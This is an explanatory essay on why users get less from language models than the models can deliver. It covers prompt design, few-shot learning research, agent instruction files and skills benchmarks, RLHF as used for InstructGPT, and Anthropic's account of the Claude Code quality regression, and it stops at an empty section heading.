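# How deployment practices close the gap between what AI models can do and what users want from them

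## What a model can do and what its users get

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Most people use one through a product such as ChatGPT, and they often get less from it than it can produce. Suppose someone has to speak at a friend's retirement party and types "Write a toast for Taylor". The result will probably be generic. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) compares this request with a fuller one, for a heartwarming toast of about five minutes to a best friend who is retiring, with some humour and good wishes for the golf course. Both requests are invented examples that the paper did not test. The same model could receive either one, but only the fuller request includes details about the friend and the kind of toast wanted.

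The *model* is the trained network before anyone builds a product around it. The *prompt* is the text it receives for one request, including any instructions the product adds. *User intent* is what the person wants done, including what they did not say or could not put into words, which in this case is nearly everything that matters about Taylor. The *interface* is everything through which a person or a task reaches the model: the screen, the prompt, the default settings and the software that runs the model.

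The product's design may be to blame for the bland toast as well as the user. A designer could put a short form before the chat box that asks who the audience is, and Subramonyam and colleagues propose a tool roughly like this. Unless the product has stored an earlier conversation about Taylor, a stronger model alone would help less than one might expect, because the golf is not in the prompt.

### From the network to the screen

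Developers begin by training a network to predict text. The network will then continue a prompt, but it may not do what the prompt asks. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023), a paper on how people steer AI systems, notes that early language models accepted prompts but were poor at following instructions. Further training changed this. In *preference tuning*, people or other models judge which of several answers is better, and the developer uses those judgments to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that this helps models interpret vague requests. Because tuning changes the weights, a tuned model is strictly speaking a different model from the original.

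The steps after tuning don't change the model's weights. They can still adapt its behavior a good deal, because models can pick up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. Our speaker could paste in two toasts from earlier parties and ask for a third in the same style. The examples have to fit in the *context window*, the most text a model can take into account at once.

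The product company then adds its own instructions, called the system prompt, which users ordinarily do not see. It also chooses default settings, including how much the model reasons before answering. A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and a *reasoning model* learns in training to produce one without being asked. More reasoning generally improves the answer but takes longer and uses more computing power.

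If the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, it also needs a *harness* (also called a scaffold), software that supplies tools such as a file editor or a web browser, manages the model's memory and determines when to stop. The last component is the screen where the user reads the result.

Any of these layers can spoil a result while the model stays the same. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, complained for weeks that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the company's products. Developers who sent requests straight to the models through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were not affected.

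On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes ran so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices and a selector to tell them so, but most stayed on medium. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that people paying for the Pro versions of the desktop app or of Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not change the default. Anthropic restored high effort as the default in Claude Code on April 7.

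The next change, on March 26, had a bug. Engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again at every later turn, so the model went on editing code without the record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users noticed that the model was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Then, on April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After the complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, and on one of them Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

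In a blog post that reuses Anthropic's title, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the harness was at fault, not the models. His conclusion relies on Anthropic's own account, and the company quantified only one of the three effects, which was small. So the case is good evidence that the layers matter, but it gives only a weak indication of how much.

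### Three places where a result can be lost

A person gets what they want from a model in three steps. The person turns an intent into a request, the model turns the request into output, and the person turns the output into a decision or finished work. A failure at any step can leave the person without the result they wanted.

Designers had terms for part of this gap long before language models. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gulfs between people and the things they use. The *gulf of execution* is the distance between wanting to do something and working out how to do it with the device. The *gulf of evaluation* is the difficulty people have in telling what the device has done and whether it is what they wanted. Norman also divided an interaction into seven stages: setting a goal, forming an intention, specifying the actions, carrying them out, perceiving the result,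 interpreting it and evaluating it against the goal.

**Intent to request.** Subramonyam and colleagues observe that designers of ordinary software could mostly assume users had already formed an intention. Someone who clicks the "Bold" button knows that they want bold text. A chat box accepts any request, which narrows the gulf of execution because users don't have to learn menus and commands, but they still have to decide exactly what to ask for. Subramonyam and colleagues use the term *gulf of envisioning* for the distance between a first intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it, and they find three gaps within it. A user may not know how to frame the task as something the model can carry out (the capability gap), how to word it to get the right result (the instruction gap), or what to expect back (the intentionality gap).

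In *The Overhang*, Ethan Mollick (2026) complains that AI systems asked for a webpage tend to put small extra headlines, which designers call eyebrows, above the headlines. Users with no background in design may not realise that they need to tell the AI to stop adding them. They could describe the eyebrows without knowing the term, so the bigger problem is probably that they don't notice them or assume they are a normal part of a webpage.

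It is often simpler to start with a vague prompt and correct the result, and Subramonyam and colleagues agree that envisioning may not be worth the effort for a merely adequate toast. They worry about work that has to be good. Reading drafts and rewriting prompts takes time, and earlier psychological research found that people fixate on the first solution they see. They then polish that draft and never look at a quite different one that would have served them better.

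**Request to output.** A person can write an excellent prompt and still get a poor answer, as Claude Code's users did when the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Missing tools or too little reasoning can have the same effect. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, and a slight change of wording can change the answer considerably. Norman's gulfs of execution and evaluation fit this step less well, because they describe what a person has to work out about a device. *Interactive AI Alignment* therefore splits the two gulfs into three for AI systems and calls the difficulty of controlling the underlying computation the *process gulf*. It is closest to the gulf of execution but also involves the gulf of evaluation, since users have to see how the system is going about a task before they can redirect it.

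**Output to decision.** The same paper calls the difficulty of checking and understanding an AI's output the *validation gulf*. Long, unstructured answers widen it, and the chat format can too. Ziems and colleagues cite research showing that the format hides how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust an answer. In an Oxford-led trial, members of the public who consulted chatbots about medical symptoms identified the relevant conditions far less often than the same models did alone.

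Users who have trouble at this last step, judging the output, often skipped the first, working out what they want. Someone who plans a toast before asking for one can judge the draft against that plan, but someone who types only the goal may be unable to say whether the model could do better, or how. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this problem from Norman's gulf of evaluation, in which the system gives unclear feedback, because here the feedback is clear but the user has nothing to compare it with.

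### A notation for the gap

Some shorthand makes it easier to keep these causes apart. Let

S(m, h, u, t)

be the score of model m, in harness or interface h, with user u, on task t. Because outputs vary, S is best understood as an average over repeated attempts. Improving the prompt template or the default settings changes h. Training people to write better requests changes u. Preference tuning changes m.

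In these terms, Anthropic's experiment with the length limits compared S(m, h₁, u, t) with S(m, h₂, u, t), changing only h, where h₁ is Claude Code with the line that set them and h₂ is Claude Code without it. The reasoning default is a messier case because the effect of h depended on u. Claude Code offered everyone the same selector, but only a few people used it.

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually yields one value of S. The testers pick a harness, write the prompts and run the model, often without involving any ordinary users. Then they publish the result as the model's score, as though it were S(m). Ziems and colleagues make a related complaint that benchmark numbers are often cut off from the context in which people use the models. The score may be accurate for the setup that produced it, but it is not a forecast for other setups.

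*Effective capability* is the value of S for a setup that one has stated: this interface, this budget, this kind of user. *Elicitation* is the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give on a task. If B(m, t) is the highest score that any interface and any user could reach with model m within some fixed budget, then the gap for a particular user is

B(m, t) − S(m, h, u, t).

Nobody can observe B directly. The best result anyone has obtained so far is a lower bound on it, and a better harness may raise that bound without any change to the model. Researchers disagree about whether such a gain should count as part of the model's capability.

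One also has to specify what S measures. If the task is to decide whether to call an ambulance, a grader could score the model's text or the person's decision, and the two scores can differ widely. A score on the text misses everything that goes wrong between the text and the decision.

### Capability overhang

A popular name for the gap is *capability overhang*, though writers have used it to mean different things. Jack Clark (2023), in *Import AI 321*, a newsletter issue from the week of GPT-4's release, used it for abilities that no one had found yet. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do, and that the same had been true of GPT-3, so nobody knew the full range of possible misuses either. In the notation above, Clark's overhang is the distance between the best result so far and B.

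By January 2026 the emphasis had moved from discovery to use. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them at scale. The term has that meaning here. Value is broader than S because it also depends on which tasks people bring to the model. It depends on organisations too. Mollick's *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026) describes a company that cannot coordinate the work of its few very productive AI users, but that problem is separate from the one facing a person who asks for a toast and gets a bland one.

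OpenAI's report *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure the gap by counting the reasoning tokens (the units of text in a model's chain of thought) used by subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus plan. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Both had the same plan, so differences in access do not explain the figure. The ratio per message was almost three, which suggests that part of the difference comes from heavy users sending more messages.

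The overhang is a gap in results, but reasoning tokens measure only effort. Heavy users may have harder problems, and a median user with easy questions may already be getting all that the model could offer. OpenAI concedes that the measure is an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the true ceiling of the tools. The German technology news site heise online, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, objected that the figures cannot show that heavier use makes anyone more productive. OpenAI also reported that 19% of active users on its Enterprise plan had never tried data analysis, but heise online replied that some of them may have no data to analyse.

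OpenAI has a commercial interest in this framing, as heise online also pointed out. If the main problem is that people use AI too little, the remedy is to use more of what OpenAI sells. The report also promotes OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads that programme, presented the overhang in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) as a divide between countries, in which the laggards risk falling behind for good. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the idea as an industry narrative, shared by OpenAI and Microsoft, that makes users the bottleneck. None of this shows that the gap is imaginary, but it is a reason to ask, each time someone blames the users, whether the vendor's own defaults contributed, as they did in Claude Code.

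Mollick, writing in September 2026, also focuses mainly on the user. He defines the overhang as the gap between what the models can do and what almost anyone is doing with them, and argues that people who bring their own advantages to AI get much more out of it. The four advantages he lists are deep knowledge of a field, wide knowledge across fields, taste, and agency. They come from a book he was about to publish, and his evidence is largely his own projects.

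One of those projects only partly fits the argument. Mollick gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the text of the book and asked for a trailer, without clear instructions. He did not know that the model could operate Blender, a complex 3D modelling program. The model used Blender to build an animated scene, added a script, voices and music, and delivered the film 45 minutes later. Mollick needed very little skill to make the request. He needed rather more to judge the result, and his knowledge let him tell within seconds that the trailer was more ominous than the book.

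## Examples and instructions in the prompt: from GPT-3 to agent skill files

Mollick got a film from GPT-6 Astra with one loosely worded request. Early language models rarely handled such requests well, and people got better results by including a few completed examples of the task in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) made this technique famous with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Until then, developers usually adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples or more. Brown and colleagues changed only the prompt, not GPT-3's weights.

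### Zero, one or a few examples

Suppose a café wants to sort its reviews. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only an instruction, such as "Say whether this review is positive or negative", followed by the review. A *one-shot* prompt adds one solved example. A *few-shot* prompt adds several, and GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens typically had room for between 10 and 100. A very short few-shot prompt for the café might look like this:

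```
The soup was cold. → negative
We stayed until closing time. → positive
I'd order the pie again. →
```

GPT-3 could only continue text. The examples make "positive" the likeliest continuation, so the model's next word is also the answer the café wants.

Examples helped a lot when the bare prompt left the task unclear. In LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the passage alone does not show that the next word must end the sentence. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions and put solved examples before them. This raised GPT-3's accuracy by about ten points, although it was lower with one example than with none, perhaps because the model needed several to pick up the pattern.

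| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (% correct) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge questions (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |

The gain on TriviaQA was smaller, as one would expect, since a few solved trivia questions don't contain the answer to the next one.

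### Recognising a task or learning one

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognising tasks it had seen in training, but some of their results suggest learning. In one test, they inserted random punctuation and spaces between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 for the original. It succeeded 8% of the time without examples and about 67% of the time with 100 examples. Such an artificial puzzle is unlikely to have been common in its training text.

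Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, took the other view. They found that a well-written zero-shot prompt could beat a few-shot prompt on GPT-3, and argued that in such cases the examples had only been helping the model locate a task it already knew. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this idea a mathematical form. In simplified notation,

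p(answer | prompt) = Σ_c p(answer | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt),

where c ranges over the concepts, roughly kinds of document or task, that the model picked up in training. Each example shifts probability towards the concept that all the examples share. After two café reviews, most of the weight should be on "sorting reviews by sentiment", and the model then answers from what it already knows about sentiment.

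If examples only help the model recognise the task, labelling them at random should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using six models, the largest of them GPT-3, and up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. With 16 examples per prompt, random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences did more damage, lowering it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words also did more damage, lowering it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples apparently helped by showing the model what the inputs looked like and which answers were allowed.

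That result depends on model size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the prompt, so that good reviews were consistently labeled negative. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score far below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, a larger OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it had mostly adopted the reversed meaning. The original GPT-3 dropped to the level of guessing but no further.

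*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated the two processes more directly. When labels were random, models could rely only on recognition, and accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased. When labels were arbitrary symbols, models had to learn them from the examples, and accuracy rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did about as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary labels. Unlike "negative", a number has no prior meaning in this task, which may explain why the model could learn arbitrary symbols but failed to follow flipped labels.

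So recognition explains most of what small models do with examples, and large models can also learn a mapping that is new to them, though Pan and colleagues caution that this apparent learning might still be an elaborate kind of recognition. The distinction matters to users who want something unusual. A café that counts "cheap" as a complaint is asking the model to override the word's ordinary meaning, and training on instructions can make that harder. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, their instruction-tuned versions. When every label in the examples was flipped, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. However, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, did adopt the flipped labels.

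Someone who can state the rule for a task should probably state it rather than rely on examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with altered rules, such as swapping plus and times. Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 44.1% when it had to infer the rule from 512 examples and 81.7% when the prompt stated the rule without examples.

### Do examples still help?

Larger context windows let prompts hold far more examples than GPT-3's could. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reported gains that continued past 2,000 examples and sometimes exceeded fine-tuning. Its tasks included sorting questions into 50 categories, which a handful of examples could not cover. In other studies, the gains stopped sooner. In *AdapShot* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. *Unveiling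 the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three examples in the prompt could match fine-tuning on 5,000, but that performance from prompt examples dropped sharply beyond about 900, while fine-tuning kept improving.

Even one example in the prompt can make a reasoning model less accurate. *From Harm to Help* (2025) placed worked solutions before problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. One solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%, even though the researchers had chosen the solutions for their relevance and some of the models had trained on reasoning in the same style. The losses were smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

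*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) explains such losses as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example shows the model how to lay out its reasoning, but the model also has to adapt to the example's style and format. A model that already reasons well gains little from the guidance but is still distracted. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) also counted cases in which models gave the example's answer instead of answering the question. Testers who still use few-shot prompts by default may be underestimating recent models, which would make a new method look better than it should when compared with those scores.

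Examples can still help, though. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that four examples improved text classification in most settings, particularly for subjective tasks. Qwen3-8B gained about ten points at detecting sarcasm, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models benefited less. The reasoning models in these studies, such as the DeepSeek-R1 family, date largely from 2025, so they provide only indirect evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

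I would distinguish between examples that teach a method and examples that reveal a preference.

A strong model may not need a worked solution to learn a method, but it cannot guess what a speaker likes in a toast, so an old toast is still a useful example.

### Instructions that stay in place

Preference-tuned models respond to plain requests, so they need examples in the prompt much less than GPT-3 did. Products now rely more on standing instructions, which the software adds to the prompt so that nobody has to retype them. One kind is the system prompt, which in Claude Code once included unsuccessful limits on answer length. Many chat products also let users save preferences for later conversations.

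Programmers write standing instructions for agents in files such as AGENTS.md. This text file, kept in a software project's folder (its *repository*), describes how the project is organised, which tools a coding agent should use and how to run the tests. Agents usually load it at the start of every session. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, and several agents can generate one on command.

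A *skill* is a folder of instructions for one type of task, sometimes with scripts or templates. Its main file, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a one-line description. The agent uses these to decide whether the skill is relevant and opens the rest only if it is, which saves space in the context window. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, including some duplicates.

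### AGENTS.md: more work, little gain

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files in a repository help coding agents. The researchers, most of them at ETH Zurich, gave four agents real bugs and feature requests from Python projects, and counted a task as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests. They took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark whose projects had no such files, so the agents worked either without a file or with one they had generated. Another 138 tasks came from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written a file, so the researchers could also test the agents with that file.

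Generated files lowered the success rate by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of a point or two. The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files increased it by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files also increased it.

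The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more files, and GPT-5.2 wrote 14 to 22% more reasoning. Most of this extra work did not lead to more solved tasks. Overviews of the repository did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner, and GPT-5.1 Mini sometimes searched for the instruction file and read it repeatedly, even though its text was already in the prompt.

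Redundancy seems to explain much of this. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documentation, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average. A file that repeats the project's README, its introductory document, gives the agent more to read and more instructions to follow, but little information it couldn't have found on its own.

Passing tests is also a narrow measure of what developers want. A file might get an agent to follow the team's conventions without changing any test result, and Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend using files for unusual requirements. The cost finding may not hold everywhere, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study in which the files made OpenAI's Codex agents more efficient.

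### SkillsBench: large gains from curated skills

The results for skills were much better. Li and colleagues assembled 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to natural science. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on each task, three times with skills and three times without. Contributors wrote the skills or took them from public collections, and reviewers rejected any that gave away a task's answer. Automatic tests graded each attempt as pass or fail.

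Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by anything from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Li and colleagues also calculated how much of the available room for improvement the skills used up:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without).

The average was 25.5%, so skills eliminated roughly a quarter of the failures.

One task asked agents to identify flood risks from river data. Without a skill, agents made up thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of attempts passed. With a skill that specified the distribution US government hydrologists use and the function calls for fitting it, 68.5% passed. The models could evidently do the calculation but did not choose it unprompted. Gains from skills were smallest in mathematics and software engineering, where models have presumably seen more of the relevant procedures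 in training.

Li and colleagues tested, on three combinations, whether models could write useful skills for themselves. One session of the agent studied the task and wrote skills without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
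| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In all three cases, agents scored lower with self-written skills than with no skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that an earlier version of the benchmark had found a loss of only 1.3 points. When Li and colleagues inspected a small number of runs, they found that the Codex and Gemini agents usually hadn't opened the skills. That shows a problem with the set-up, but it cannot by itself explain a drop of 11 points, because an unopened file should not change the score. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the run before the agent had produced a solution.

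Other self-written skills stated errors as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without checking and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, which makes the example weaker evidence against self-written skills.

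### When added context gets in the way

Curated skills also lowered performance on 13 of the 87 tasks, though the largest average loss was only 7.4 points. Some prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked. Others led the agent away from a better approach it would have taken unaided, or toward a tool it could not debug. Models tend to follow what is in the prompt, so an instruction that is right in general can still make a particular task harder.

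Length itself may be a problem. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* found that as high-quality context grew longer, performance eventually fell below what the model achieved without it. In SkillsBench, tasks with the longest skill documents gained only 0.7 points, against about 20 for tasks with short or medium ones. But the longest group had only five tasks, which were different from those in the other groups, so length may not be the cause. Gloaguen and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a repository file and success.

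SkillsBench reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality, so the two evaluations don't show that skills work and AGENTS.md files don't. Real users have to find a good skill first. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of the tasks under more realistic conditions and found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load or pick them out from a collection of 34,000. The more useful difference between skills and AGENTS.md files is probably their content. The flood skill supplied a method the agents were not using, while many repository files described things the agents could look up.

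The biggest improvement in the ETH Zurich study came from rewriting the task descriptions, rather than from either kind of file. As a check on their method, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model make the SWE-bench task descriptions clearer and more detailed. With no AGENTS.md file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and a much smaller Qwen model's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. An ordinary user would be unlikely to match that gain, because the model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the correct solution, though it was instructed not to reveal it.

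## Preference tuning: InstructGPT and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A clearer task description helped coding agents more than any instruction file did, but someone had to write that description. Preference tuning can spare users some of this work because a tuned model responds better to a short, plain request. OpenAI made its preference-tuned InstructGPT models the default in its API in January 2022.

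GPT-3 often continued a plain request instead of carrying it out. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, a plausible continuation of a web page that began with that request. The tuned model, InstructGPT, wrote the story. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, but they did not pick among the outputs.

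### From ranked answers to a tuned model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, after a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's Playground web page. Labellers had to infer what each customer wanted and skip any prompt that was too unclear.

Labelers first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. This step, called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), already made the model much better at following instructions.

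For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. OpenAI used the pairs to train a *reward model*, a separate network with 6 billion weights. It takes a prompt and an answer, and outputs a number that estimates how much a labeller would like the answer.

Finally, OpenAI ran the SFT model on about 31,000 customer prompts, scored its answers with the reward model and adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Labellers did not have to read the answers at this stage, which kept the training cheap. But the model was learning to satisfy the reward model's prediction of what labellers would prefer, and that prediction could be wrong.

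### The reward and the penalty for drift

For each pair of answers, the reward model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The difference between two answers' scores therefore determines the predicted probability that a labeller would choose the first answer over the second.

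Suppose x is the request for Taylor's retirement toast, and a labeller prefers a draft with a golf joke to a solemn one. If the reward model scores the golf draft 1.5 and the solemn draft 0.5, the difference is 1. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is then σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The correction is proportional to one minus the probability, so the reward model changes more when it ranks the drafts backwards (0.73) than when it ranks them correctly (0.27).

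This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. It also doesn't record why the labeller preferred an answer. If labellers like a certain tone, the reward model will learn to score that tone highly whether or not users need it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened with hedging. They had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and when they asked the tuned model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result.

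The reinforcement learning step then maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ].

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model gave it. The logarithm of their ratio grows when training makes an answer much more likely than it was at the start, so subtracting it penalises drift. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In the last term, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and γ controls how strongly training rewards the model for still predicting such passages well.

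The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on answers like those of the SFT model, and its scores are less reliable for answers unlike them. Without the penalty, training can lead the model to give odd answers that score highly but that no labeller would like.

If γ is zero, the objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

If one answer scores d points higher than another, the solution therefore multiplies its odds against the other by e^(d/β). The golf draft leads by 1 point, so its odds against the solemn draft rise by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. These settings are invented, and real training only approximates the solution. Still, a small, consistent bias in the reward can change behaviour a lot if the penalty is weak.

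Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution in 2023 to do without a separate reward model. Their method, *direct preference optimisation*, rearranges the equation so that the reward equals β log(π / π_SFT) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' rewards, so the developer can apply the pairwise loss directly to the language model.

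### What the labellers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tuned models of three sizes and tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest tuned model, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size the preference was strong:

| Alternative to the 175-billion InstructGPT model | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
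|---|---|
| GPT-3 with the plain prompt | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of academic tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another such collection | 79% |

The few-shot prompt was a serious attempt to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Two of the researchers competed, spending an hour each looking for the best wording, and the paper used the winner's. It closed part of the gap, but most customers would have had to write their own prompts, with less skill.

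FLAN and T0 probably did worse because their tasks didn't match what customers asked for. Academic collections favour tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The results did not change significantly when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, rather than prompts written for InstructGPT, which might have favoured the tuned model. New labellers who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

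The labellers mostly rewarded the model with 1.3 billion weights for attempting the right task in a suitable form, which is a real improvement for someone who types a plain request. It does not have more knowledge than the model with 175 billion weights, and the labellers' preference is little evidence of which model could do more for an expert user.

Tuning also lowered the models' scores on SQuAD and DROP, two tests of reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an *alignment tax*. Mixing in the original training text, the γ term in the objective, reduced the declines on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The tuned model still scored below GPT-3 on translation, DROP and a later version of SQuAD. Raising β instead of mixing in that text lowered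 the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

The labellers were also not the people who had written the prompts. A labeller who read "Write a toast for Taylor", for example, would never have met Taylor. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers could misjudge what a customer wanted, and labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### ChatGPT: a similar model behind a chat screen

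OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to the launch announcement, the company trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT but slightly different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, partly to collect public feedback on its flaws. "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," the OpenAI scientist Liam Fedus told MIT Technology Review in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). Jan Leike, who then led the company's alignment team, told the magazine that the model was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors and that the same basic models had been in the API for almost a year. He said the difference was that the model better fitted what people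 wanted to do with it, and that they could reach it through a chat.

In an interview also titled *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, OpenAI cofounder John Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2024) that in the years before ChatGPT's launch, people could steer OpenAI's base models with elaborate prompts, and that OpenAI built the instruction-following models to make prompting easier. Chat continued that effort by letting users correct a disappointing answer in their next message instead of rewriting their original prompt.

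ChatGPT is a popular example of an interface that let people use abilities a model already had. Its makers' accounts support that reading but don't isolate the interface's effect, because OpenAI changed the training data at the same time and offered ChatGPT free to people who would never have opened an API account. ChatGPT's popularity shows that many more people wanted to use the model in this form, but nobody measured how much better their results were.

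### Does tuning unlock abilities or teach them?

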